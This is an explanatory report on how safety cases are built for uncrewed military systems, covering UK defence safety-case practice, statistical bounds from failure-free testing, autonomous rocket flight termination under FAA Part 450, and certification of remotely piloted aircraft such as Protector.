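# Safety arguments for uncrewed military systems with fixed missions, human control or autonomous decision-making

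## What a safety argument for an uncrewed system must show

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, vessels, ground vehicles and weapons that operate with nobody aboard. Some follow a preloaded course, others obey a remote crew, and others use sensor data to decide part of what they do. Any of them can unintentionally harm people by falling on them, running into them or, if armed, firing at the wrong target. So before one enters service, its owner must argue from evidence that it is acceptably safe, and someone else must accept the argument.

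Engineers seek assurance, which *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines as justified confidence that a system has the properties required of it. Safety arguments have traditionally relied heavily on a known mission and a person in control. A mission is known if its route or area, duration, permitted actions and end conditions are all settled before launch. The argument then has to cover only what can happen on that mission. If a person is in control, the argument can rely on that person to deal with what the engineers missed. Both provide less support as the machine makes more decisions in situations that nobody listed.

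### The parts of a safety case

British defence, like many hazardous industries, presents the argument as a safety case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the UK's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, defines this in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The practice spread after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced piecemeal rules with general goals, and spread further after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* now requires a safety case for every aircraft on the UK military register.

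In an invented example, an army wants to fly an uncrewed aircraft round a fixed 40-kilometre loop over a firing range, by day, to photograph targets. The top claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe to fly that loop in those conditions. No single test can establish so broad a claim, so the argument's author divides it by hazard: the aircraft might hit another aircraft, crash on somebody, or leave the range. Each hazard has its own claim and evidence. The author supports the collision claim with the order closing the airspace and the records of how controllers enforce it, and the crash claim with the procedure for clearing the range and a calculation of where the wreck would land from each point on the loop. The evidence that the aircraft will stay within the range comes from fifty flights on which engineers fed the autopilot false headings. Each time, a runtime monitor (a simple, separately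 verified function that watches a complex controller and overrides it when necessary) cut the engine before the aircraft reached the boundary.

The whole argument rests on assumptions that the author asserts without proof: that the staff have cleared the ground, that the monitor holds a current map, and that nobody jams satellite navigation. The division into three hazards also depends on the claim that there are no others. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, call this a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but warn that a real case must include and justify them.

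They also want the author to write down the reasons why the case might be wrong, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a radar track showing the aircraft outside the range last month. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the claim without showing that it is false. If engineers flew all fifty boundary tests in still air, the aircraft may still be safe in a crosswind, but the tests are not evidence that it is.

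For a system to be "acceptably safe" under British law, its owner must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2023) also requires the remaining risk to be tolerable to society. It treats this as a separate test because an owner can take every practicable precaution and still leave a risk that the public would not accept.

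A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. After the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's review criticised the ministry's safety cases for their length, their language and the lack of involvement of the people who operated the aircraft, and complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". The Military Aviation Authority's manual draws the same lesson from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who says that evidence without an argument leaves the reader to guess what it proves. Kelly also holds that nobody can argue that a system is safe without specifying its context of use. According to the manual, commercial aviation can rely on separate arguments from manufacturer, maintainer and airline because its flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context, which military flying lacks. If the photographic aircraft flew over a village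 instead of a range, two of the three branches of its safety argument would fail, even though the aircraft itself had not changed.

### What goes missing with the operator

Bloomfield and colleagues split their top claim into three parts, as is common in UK defence: the requirements must capture everything needed for safety, the design must meet those requirements when the system is deployed, and the system must continue to meet them in service. All three parts implicitly depend on an operator.

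Requirements for a crewed machine can be vague because a competent person completes them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, where the driver "fills in" many details that no instruction mentions. Without a driver, the developers must supply those details beforehand. For example, one sample requirement in the Adelard templates is to always yield to traffic on the left. Any driver would understand this, but an engineer has to specify what counts as traffic, how far away it has to be, and how often the machine may fail to detect it, since nobody can guarantee that a learned component will never fail. The templates therefore recommend setting an explicit threshold of acceptable performance.

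During design, engineers normally trace each requirement to the component that fulfils it and to the test that checks that component. With a neural network, they may be able to trace it only to the whole network or to a broad set of training data. Inspection then provides less evidence, so more of the safety argument has to rest on measured performance. Removing the operator also removes a safeguard against design errors that everyone overlooked, so conventional components such as monitors have to compensate.

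An operator who hears an odd noise or distrusts a frozen reading can turn back. Without an operator, the safety case must include how the machine will respond to each such event. It must also define a fallback state, such as loitering, surfacing or stopping, for when the machine cannot continue safely. Software updates add another difficulty because they may arrive faster than the usual process can review and approve them.

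The templates are useful as a list of obligations but weaker as evidence that anybody can meet them for a weapon. The paper that presents them considers a transport vehicle on reasonably well-managed terrain and a surveillance drone, both with passive defences only. It sets aside the law and ethics of autonomous war-fighting, leaves the integration of the human role to future work, and says that such modest use cases reflect how hard it is to justify the safety of machine learning.

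Regulators outside defence have similar concerns. Abeywickrama and colleagues report a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 at which six British bodies, including the nuclear, rail, maritime and civil aviation authorities, discussed autonomous inspection robots. Participants wanted systematic hazard analysis, simulated and physical trials, tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI, and evidence that human operators can intervene effectively. The groups that considered particular robots also wanted an account of how the robot copes when no human is there to intervene. To meet both of these last two demands, a safety argument must treat each function separately. Where it relies on a supervisor, it must prove that the supervisor is effective, and where it lacks that proof, the safeguard must be in the machine. Because the workshop collected opinions, it indicates what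 regulators will ask for but not whether meeting their requests would keep people safe.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2023 policy also distinguishes between equipment that is "safe to operate" and equipment that people "operate safely". The senior official who runs the acquisition programme is accountable for the equipment being safe to operate. The user, normally in a military command, is accountable for operating it safely, and has to keep it within its defined method of use, operating envelope and configuration. For the photographic aircraft, the programme is responsible for ensuring that the monitor works, and the user is responsible for launching only by day over a cleared range.

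Autonomy moves parts of airmanship across that line. If the aircraft itself judges whether the weather is fit to fly in, that judgement becomes a property of the equipment, and the programme has to argue for it before delivery. The 2023 policy has one paragraph on autonomous systems. It requires the programme or the user to consider their assurance actively and to use "appropriate models", but doesn't name any. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), revised this September, keeps both terms. It advises users to revise the risk assessment before they use equipment outside the parameters of its safety case, to check in service that the case's assumptions still hold, and to review the case at least every two years, during which a learned controller might go through many versions.

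### Two scales: the mission and the control

People often describe autonomy as a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, drawn up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines, has ten levels and ends with a machine that works without human supervision. A safety argument can mostly rely on four broader terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action in question until a person commands or approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system makes the decisions for some functions and leaves others to a person. A fully autonomous system completes its task with no human action after launch.

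The difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is clearest when the radio fails or the supervisor hesitates. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one that a person can only veto fires anyway. The same machine may also have different levels of human control for different functions. For example, it may steer itself but need approval to fire.

None of this says how much of the task anyone knew beforehand. London's Docklands Light Railway runs autonomously, yet barriers keep people off the track and signals govern every movement, and McDermid and colleagues credit systems of this sort with good safety records. They contrast it with self-driving cars and with robots that share a factory floor with workers, which act in surroundings that they can observe only in part, towards goals that their makers can define only in part. The railway and the car can have equally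 little human control. What separates them is the operating domain: the stated conditions, such as area, weather, traffic and communications, in which the designers argue that the system is safe. (The same group's SACE method, which builds a safety case around that domain, comes up again with the large underwater vehicle.)

The eight cases ahead fall on the two scales roughly as follows.

| Case | How fully the mission is known before launch | What a person controls during it |
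|---|---|---|
| Flight termination on rockets | Almost fully: trajectory and limits are preset | Nothing, where the rocket carries an autonomous unit |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Partly: planned for each sortie, often changed in flight | A ground crew directs the flight while the link holds |
| Patriot air defence | Partly: the defended area, but not what will fly into it | Approval of each launch, or only the power to stop it |
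| Large underwater vehicle | Largely: area, task and duration, but not every obstacle | Nothing while out of contact |
| Uncrewed ships | Partly: the route, but not the encounters | A remote crew may watch and take over |
| Combat aircraft flown by learned software | Bounded in trials, open in combat | In trials, a pilot can take over |
| Drones that find and strike targets | Partly: area and kind of target, but not the target itself | Anything from approval of each strike to nothing |
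| Software agents that plan the mission | Little: the software composes the task | A person approves or rejects the plan |

The rocket and the most independent strike drone have the same answer in the right-hand column, but they probably need different safety arguments.

### What each support is worth in missions

Suppose every mission has the same unknown probability p of ending in a dangerous failure, and that no mission affects another. The chance that n missions in a row go well is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be an extraordinary piece of luck. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance:

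(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

To claim with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 missions, an operator needs 29,956 missions without one. If one dangerous failure occurs during the trials, the requirement rises to about 47,400 missions. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the same reasoning for fatal accidents in automated driving, with a multiplier that rises from 2.99 at 95% confidence to 9.21 at 99.99%. Multiplying 10,000 missions by 9.21 gives about 92,100 missions without a dangerous failure to make the same claim at 99.99% confidence.

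Few military programmes can fly that often before entering service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) supposes that flight tests might supply a thousand flights before an airliner is certified. By the formula above, these would support a claim no better than about 1 failure in 334 flights. Under the paper's proposal, flight tests and confidence from the way engineers developed the software need only justify the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Those months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. This is persuasive for airliners, since next year's flights will look like this year's. It is less persuasive for a military fleet, which is smaller and may go to war after spending its first years on exercises.

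A supervisor who catches 9 in 10 dangerous failures, regardless of their cause, reduces the testing the machine needs. Harm occurs only if the machine fails and the supervisor misses the failure, so the two probabilities multiply. To keep the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000, the machine's own probability of dangerous failure can be as high as 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating that takes 2,995 missions without a dangerous failure, about a tenth of the number needed without a supervisor. This reduction explains why programmes are so reluctant to remove the supervisor.

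The safety argument can take credit for a supervisor only if testing supports it. Testers can stage failures, and 29 in a row without a miss show with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses no more than 1 failure in 10. Two separate 95% claims guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true, and a joint 95% raises the counts to 3,688 missions and 36 staged failures. This is still far less testing than 27,000 extra missions. The result holds only if the staged failures resemble real ones and the supervisor is as tired and busy as on an ordinary night.

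Knowledge of the design can also reduce the number of failure-free missions needed. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) review conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports and then assumes the most pessimistic distribution that fits it. Suppose analysis of the design justifies 90% confidence, before any mission, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic distribution puts all of that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the 1-in-10,000 limit. By Bayes' rule, about 8,300 failure-free missions then raise confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim to 95%. If the prior confidence is 50% instead, about 32,700 are needed, which is more than the plain test requires. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence,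 and 90% would be hard to defend for a neural network that nobody can trace to its requirements.

All these calculations assume independence and representativeness. Independence has to hold between one mission and the next, and Salako and Zhao list reasons why it may not: bad weather can produce a run of consecutive errors, and a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. In the extreme case, where missions come in batches of ten that succeed or fail together, 29,956 missions provide only as much evidence as about 2,996 independent ones, and the bound rises back to 1 in 1,000. They also show that an assessor who doubts independence, and who began with too little confidence in the system, will eventually lose confidence as the record of failure-free missions grows. Past some point, the more believable explanation for that record is that the system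 fails in long streaks and the testing happened to fall between them.

The supervisor's errors must also be independent of the machine's. The supervisor's 9 in 10 catch rate must hold for the failures the machine actually produces, including those where fog or a misleading display deceives both at once. If the supervisor catches only half of the machine's failures, the combined figure is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The Patriot case shows how this can happen.

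### When the mission is open

Representativeness means that the test missions resemble future missions, with each condition occurring about as often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an airliner's terrain warning system. Finding conditions in which the system fails shows that failure is possible, but a certifier also needs to know how often those conditions occur across the fleet.

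If testers know how often each operating condition occurs in use, they can correct for a test that covers some conditions too heavily. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and re-weights the results by how often each class should occur in use. Suppose a vessel has no failures in 900 trials in calm seas and 2 failures in 100 trials in rough seas. The raw failure rate is 0.2%, but if the vessel will spend half its service in rough seas, the expected rate is half of 2%, or 1%, which is five times higher. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the time spent in rough seas, which a ferry's logbook can provide but which has to be guessed for a warship on its first deployment.

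An open mission requires many more guesses about conditions. Six conditions, such as weather, light, terrain, traffic, communications and enemy activity, with five possible values each, give 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. A seventh would raise the total to 78,125. If all 15,625 combinations are equally likely, 29,956 missions would cover each one about twice on average but miss about 2,300 of them entirely.

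Strictly, the formula still holds. If future missions come from the same mix as the tests, 29,956 failure-free test missions support the claim however many combinations there are, because the combinations the tests missed will be rare in service too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers a rule for when to stop. They keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure, and deploy the system once that bound drops below a threshold. This guarantee, too, is for inputs drawn independently from the distribution the testers used.

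A fixed mission nearly meets that condition. If the plan settles four of the six conditions, 25 combinations remain, and the same 29,956 missions provide nearly 1,200 for each. That is enough to support a claim of about 1 failure in 400 for any one combination, and enough for engineers to notice if the machine is performing badly in one. On an open mission, the commander picks the conditions and may send the machine for weeks into a single combination that no test covered. An enemy who discovers which combination defeats the machine will also create it as often as possible, however rare it was in the trials.

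## Autonomous flight termination on rockets with known trajectories

A rocket carrying a satellite to orbit has a nearly fixed mission. Engineers set its path, the timing of every engine burn and the end point before launch, and the powered ascent usually takes about ten minutes. A rocket full of propellant could do great harm if it came down on a town. For decades, an officer on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket that strayed. Since 2017, an onboard computer has made that decision on a growing number of American launches, and the regulator accepts this.

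### The officer and the switch

A flight termination system usually consists of explosive charges that split the propellant tanks, which ends the thrust and lets the propellant burn or disperse in the air instead of on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX launch pioneered autonomous termination system* describes the older arrangement, in which a human operator watched the rocket's path and triggered the charges if it strayed and endangered the public. At Cape Canaveral, the range safety officer gave this command by hand until 2017, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. DSIAC counts over 3,500 launches there in 70 years.

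The officer's main guide was the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Ignoring air drag and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h, climbing at speed v_z and moving forward at speed v_x, would stay in the air for

t = (v_z + √(v_z² + 2gh)) / g

and land a distance v_x × t ahead. At a height of 40 km, climbing at 800 m/s and moving forward at 1,000 m/s, it would fall for 203 seconds and land 203 km ahead. While the engines burn, the impact point moves much faster than the rocket. If this rocket gains 20 m/s of forward speed every second and climbs at a steady rate, its impact point moves about 14 km in 2.5 seconds.

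According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, because sending the command also took time. The limits therefore had to lie well short of the places they protected, and a hurried officer could destroy a rocket needlessly. Losing data could also lead to the needless destruction of a rocket. In May 2017, range safety staff in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because they had stopped receiving valid data. The company investigated and attributed the problem to ground equipment that a contractor had misconfigured. It found nothing wrong with the rocket.

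The ground equipment was itself a large safety system. Under the old licensing rule, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, it included the switches, software, transmitters, antennas, any auxiliary stations, and the air conditioning. The whole system had to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. That figure did not cover the officer's judgement, because the rule's list of components begins at the switch.

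### How the onboard system decides

The replacement is an autonomous flight safety system. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a presentation of NASA's prototype, defines it as an independent, self-contained subsystem on the launch vehicle that uses configurable rules, set by range safety officials, to decide whether to destroy the vehicle. People therefore still decide what counts as a dangerous flight, but before launch.

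In NASA's design, the software consists of a common core, called the Core Autonomous Safety Software, that does the calculations, a "wrapper" that connects the core to a particular rocket, and a mission data load that contains the limits and rules for a particular flight. Satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, supply the rocket's position and velocity. According to Cherry and Russett's *CASS Operational Release Comparison*, the core calculates a separate impact point from each tracking sensor and feeds the results to a script of mission rules. One class of rules can issue the termination command, and another, called safing rules, can disable the termination system once the flight no longer needs it.

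A hypothetical rule might terminate the flight if the impact point is west of a line 30 km off the coast for three readings in a row. Another might terminate it if no sensor has given a valid position for four seconds and the rocket could have reached the line in that time. The US licensing rule, which eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* gives as it stood in August 2026, similarly requires the system to end the flight if the tracking data are invalid and further flight could cross a limit.

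NASA's autonomous flight termination system has two processing units, each with redundant sensor inputs, and either unit can trigger termination without the other's agreement. This design puts public safety ahead of preserving the payload. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a stray rocket and a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering on a healthy one, and that the two units fail independently. With either unit able to trigger termination, the pair would miss 1 stray rocket in 10,000 and destroy almost 2 healthy ones in 10,000. If both had to agree, the pair would miss nearly 1 stray rocket in 50 but destroy only 1 healthy one in 100 million.

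### From trial flights to the ranges

NASA's Kennedy and Wallops centres flew a prototype autonomous flight termination system on a small sounding rocket at White Sands, New Mexico, in April 2006. The prototype had two independently programmed processors with different mission rules. One set of rules was written so that a normal flight would not trigger anything. The core software received its first certification in July 2015. According to Cherry and Russett, it had 13,460 lines of code, few enough for people to review line by line.

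SpaceX flew several versions of the autonomous flight termination system before anyone relied on them. The 30th Space Wing's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* mentions multiple engineering test flights and risk-reduction flights, and says that CRS-10, a cargo launch to the International Space Station, was the first to use the system actively to protect the public. So something else still protected the public on the earlier flights, and a mistake by the new software would have meant only lost data. CRS-10 flew on a Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017, and the 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX's CRS-10 launch* describes it as the first launch with an autonomous system on either of the Air Force's two ranges.

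Air Force officials talked mainly about cost and launch pace. General Jay Raymond, then head of Space Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change would require fewer radars and less telemetry. The 45th Space Wing's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* also lists savings on backup power supplies, ground software and test equipment. Neither source compares measured error rates for the computer and the officer.

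In 2020, NASA began full development of a common flight termination unit that any launch company could adapt to its own rocket. Before the official certification tests, the team reported "greater than 99% confidence" that the software would pass, according to Space Coast Daily's *NASA Releases Autonomous Flight Termination Unit Software to Launch Industry*. This is a much weaker claim than 99% confidence that the software is safe.

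Mobility Engineering Technology, in an article about a company that sells the hardware, reported that federal ranges would require an autonomous unit on every vehicle from 2025. However, Part 450, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) licensing rule for commercial launches, still allows a system with parts on the ground. In March, the FAA (2026) announced that it would now license all launches under this rule, which replaces four older ones.

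### Why a known trajectory makes risk computable

If engineers know where a rocket should be at every second, they can work out where its wreckage would fall after a failure at any of them. They can then estimate the expected number of casualties, which is the average over many imaginary repetitions of the launch. For each phase of flight they multiply three numbers and add up the results:

expected casualties = sum over phases of (failure probability × casualty area × population density)

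The casualty area is the total ground area where falling debris would seriously injure or kill anyone standing there. Suppose the chance of failure in one phase is 0.01, the casualty area is 0.001 km² (1,000 square metres), and 5 people live on each square kilometre below. The phase then contributes 0.01 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.00005 expected casualties, which is half the FAA's limit of 0.0001 for a whole launch.

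A complete invented launch might look like this:

| Phase | Failure probability | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the evacuated launch site | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Past a thinly settled coast | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.00005 |
| Over open ocean | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| Across distant land before orbit | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.00002 |
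| Whole launch | 0.031 | | | 0.0000701 |

The launch passes, but if the planned path ran past a stretch of coast with 10 people per square kilometre, the total would be about 0.00012 and the operator would have to move the path or keep people away. The result also depends on the failure probability. If the rocket were new and had a 1 in 10 chance of failing along the coast, that phase alone would exceed the limit five times over. To prevent optimistic estimates, the rule requires developers of a vehicle with fewer than two flights to take account of the outcomes of earlier vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances.

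A real analysis replaces each of the three numbers with a model. It has to include winds, how the vehicle breaks up, where people are at that time of day, and how well buildings shelter them. The operator must also keep the risk to any one member of the public to no more than 1 in a million per launch, and close enough airspace to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to no more than 1 in a million.

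Expected casualties are an average, so a risk of rare disaster can still meet the limit. A 1 in a million chance of injuring 100 people comes to exactly 0.0001 expected casualties and would pass. The FAA therefore also looks at conditional expected casualties, which assume that the failure has already happened. In the simple model, this is the casualty area multiplied by the population density, without the failure probability. The result is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 along the coast and 0.0005 × 40 = 0.02 for the distant land, although the distant land phase contributes less to total expected casualties.

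These figures determine how good the termination system must be. Federal Register (2025) sets two grades for operators that rely on ending the flight to protect the public. Above 0.01 conditional casualties, the operator needs a "highly reliable" system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a system that meets less demanding requirements is enough. At 0.001 or below, the operator need not rely on flight termination to guard against such disasters. The operator would need the lower grade for the coast and the higher grade for the distant land.

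Termination can greatly reduce expected casualties. Suppose that, without it, 1 launch in 1,000 would hit a city with 2,000 people per square kilometre. With a casualty area of 0.001 km², this adds 0.002 expected casualties per launch, 20 times the limit. A system that fails to destroy only 1 in 1,000 such rockets cuts this to 0.000002, excluding the risk from the debris of successful terminations, which the rule also requires the operator to count. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the fault that sends the rocket off course doesn't also disable the termination system, which is why the system has its own sensors and processors.

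### What stands behind 0.999

Part 450 requires a highly reliable system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. This requirement applies separately to the part on the vehicle and any part on the ground. Two parts that each just meet it would together fail about 2 times in 1,000, so a system wholly on board should in theory be somewhat more reliable, provided that the sensors and software it has taken over are as reliable as the rest of the system.

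Demonstrating 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence takes 2,995 successes in a row, by the zero-failure formula. A launch tests whether the flight termination system will destroy a stray rocket only if the rocket strays, because a normal flight shows only that the system did not fire by mistake. If 1 launch in 100 goes astray, an operator would expect to need 299,500 launches, which would take almost 3,000 years at 100 launches a year.

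Analysis and testing of the parts therefore replace flights. Under the older rule, in Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an operator had to build a statistical model of the whole system from its components. It also had to look for single failure points, where one broken part can disable the whole system, and for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that can trigger or block a function even when no part has failed. The current rule still requires analyses that calculate reliability. It also requires qualification tests of the design, acceptance tests of the hardware and checks before flight, and the operator must measure the vibration, heat and other conditions that the parts are exposed to in flight.

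Redundancy makes the required reliability of 0.999 attainable. Two independent units that each fail 3 times in 100 will both fail 9 times in 10,000, which meets the requirement. A laboratory can show with 95% confidence that one unit fails no more than 3% of the time by running 99 tests without a failure. But if 1 in 10 of a unit's failures has a cause that also disables the other unit, such as a shared software error, the pair fails about 37 times in 10,000, four times as often. Testing the units separately would not reveal the problem.

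Counting components cannot show that they share no software errors, so Part 450 sets requirements for how software is developed. A team independent of the developers must test the safety-critical parts, no one may approve their own work, and each requirement must be traceable to evidence that it was verified. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) tells applicants to match this effort to how critical each item is. Cherry and Russett note that anyone who adopts a corrected version of the core software is responsible for recertifying it.

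The regulator has therefore accepted a calculated reliability for the hardware and a disciplined process for the software. Both are reasonable for a small program that does arithmetic on position and velocity, but the reliability figure depends on whether the engineers' model includes every way the system can fail.

### Late and mistaken terminations

SpaceX launched the first complete Starship from Texas on 20 April 2023. Engines failed, and the rocket lost steering and began to tumble. The company reported that the onboard system issued the destruct command and that every detonator fired as expected, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and nobody was hurt. A tumbling rocket's impact point doesn't move far because its thrust keeps changing direction. The impact point of the accelerating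 rocket in the earlier example would have moved about 260 km in 40 seconds.

The decision to terminate Starship's first flight was correct, so the flight is not evidence against automating that decision. A human officer would have fired the same charges and waited just as long for the flight to end. The flight did show that firing the charges does not always end a flight promptly. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the delay between the breach of a limit and the moment when the system should activate, but Starship's delay came after activation. In September 2023 the FAA closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, which included more analysis and testing of the safety system, and SpaceX requalified the system before flying again. SpaceX reported that on the second flight, that November, the system detected a rule violation and destroyed the upper stage. This is encouraging,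 but one success is little evidence that the system is 0.999 reliable.

A preset limit can also be wrong. In March 2024 the first Kairos rocket, built by the Japanese company Space One, destroyed itself five seconds after lift-off and fell back onto the launch site. The company later explained that the motor had produced slightly less thrust than its engineers had predicted, so the rocket was too slow for the limits they had set. The system followed its rules, but the engineers had based those rules on an inaccurate prediction of a normal flight. An officer might have let the rocket climb for a few more seconds, or might have relied on the same prediction and destroyed it.

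Autonomy probably helped on Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, because an officer would have had to decide whether to destroy the upper stage without the rocket's own data. SpaceX lost contact with the stage before it had broken any of the rules that trigger its destruction. The company concluded from later analysis that the onboard system had triggered on its own and that the vehicle had broken up as expected, about three minutes after contact was lost. Debris still fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where the authorities received a report of damage to a car, and air traffic controllers held or diverted airliners to avoid it. All these accounts of what the safety systems did come from the companies that built the rockets.

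### Destruction as a fallback state

The computer took over a narrow job from the officer, who had only to decide whether to destroy the rocket and mostly did so by comparing an impact point with lines on a map. NASA's engineers could build the mission rules from the types of rule that officers already used. The software needs the rocket's position and speed, but it doesn't have to tell a fishing boat from a warship or judge a stranger's intentions, because other people clear the danger areas before launch.

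Self-destruction is acceptable as a fallback state because no one is aboard and the debris should fall where there are few or no people. The safety argument concerns risk to the public, so it does not count the loss of an expensive rocket. The FAA defines a flight safety system more broadly, as one that ends the flight in a controlled way, which can include shutting down the engines so that the vehicle can land. Because ending a flight can sometimes increase the overall risk to the public compared with letting it continue, Part 450 requires operators to set limits that avoid such terminations. Destroying a crewed rocket endangers the people aboard, and NASA has issued separate guidance on certifying the termination software for crewed flights.

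Military use can also remove the justification for flight termination. The United States fits destruct systems to ballistic missiles for test flights over a range, but not to the missiles it keeps ready for war. In wartime, a false alarm would waste the weapon, and an enemy might look for ways to cause one.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to Part 450, with public comments closing on 9 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, expects a wider overhaul of launch licensing in 2027. One of the proposed changes would let operators switch off the ability to abort for a single phase of flight and switch it on again later (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). This makes sense where destroying the rocket would protect nobody, such as over empty ocean before it crosses inhabited land. But the safety argument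 would have to show that the system reliably switches back on.

Another proposal would settle how to calculate conditional casualties when a rocket strays. Some applicants have calculated separate figures for flights that the system aborts and flights that continue outside their limits, but the FAA wants a single average for each failure mode. If the figures were 0.002 and 0.015 and the two outcomes were equally likely, the average would be 0.0085, which meets the limit of 0.01 even though the figure for unaborted flights exceeds it.

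The remaining proposal covers vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled, through natural decay. The FAA considers flight abort inapplicable to them and says that none is close to reliable enough to exempt its operator from the casualty calculation. It would instead let operators show that the vehicle breaks into pieces too small for any single event to be expected to injure several people. The safety argument has to depend on the debris that reaches the ground because nobody can predict where it will land.

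## Remotely piloted aircraft with a crew on the ground

A surveillance aircraft flies for many hours, often near towns and airliners, and then has to land. Its operators can rarely use self-destruction as a fallback, so the safety argument relies on a crew on the ground who change the route in flight, talk to air traffic controllers and deal with faults. The RAF's Protector, an armed version of the American MQ-9B, flies under the control of a crew at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, whereas the British Army's smaller Watchkeeper flew and landed itself while its crew sent commands and watched the displays. Five Watchkeepers crashed between 2014 and 2018. In two of those crashes, the crew had switched off protections, apparently without realising what the software might do next.

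### How a military air system safety case is built

The Military Aviation Authority's manual includes ground equipment vital to safe flight in the "air system". Protector's safety case therefore has to cover the control station and radio links as well as the aircraft. It also has to cover training, personnel, information, doctrine, organisation, infrastructure and logistics, because even a sound aircraft is unsafe with a half-trained crew.

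The manual's model has five elements. In an invented example, the RAF wants to fly 20-hour surveillance sorties from Waddington to the North Sea and back:

- The context describes those sorties, including the airspace, the weather limits and the towns along the way.
- The hazard section lists what could kill someone and who controls each hazard. For an engine failure near a town, the maker supplies the engine's failure rate, planners supply a current map of emergency landing sites, and the crew has to choose one within gliding distance.
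- The compliance section shows that the system meets the flying regulations, or explains why it doesn't.
- The confidence section explains why anyone should believe the other claims, for example because independent engineers have challenged the evidence.
- The safety management section describes how the RAF will notice when something changes, such as a new housing estate beside one of the emergency sites.

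The senior responsible owner, who runs the acquisition programme, has to start this work before the aircraft exists. According to the manual, equipment teams have often led it instead, and the Authority's audits found that programmes poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case. The precautions needed to keep an aircraft safe in service then often restricted what commanders could do with it. The Authority commissioned a review and accepted its recommendation to endorse the case at key milestones and before registering an aircraft.

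When an aircraft is in service, the commanders accountable for the risk to life are called duty holders. For Watchkeeper in 2015, the operating duty holder was the head of Joint Helicopter Command. Below him was a delivery duty holder in an Army brigade, who had his own safety team. Neither ran the programme that supplied the instructors and trained the first crews.

### What Protector's certificate settled

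The Authority granted Protector a military type certificate on 29 April 2025. The certificate approves the design, so it applies to every aircraft built to it. Jennings (2025), in *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service*, reported a planned fleet of 16, expected to enter service later that year. General Atomics, which makes Protector, announced in *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) that the Authority had assessed the aircraft against STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft, and cleared it to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. The RAF no longer has to keep it in specially restricted airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025).

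This strongly supports the claim that the aircraft is unlikely to fall out of the sky, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the system. The original edition of the NATO standard excluded crew training, separation from other aircraft, the carriage and release of weapons, and flight that the crew could not predict. A safety case needs other evidence for claims about these areas.

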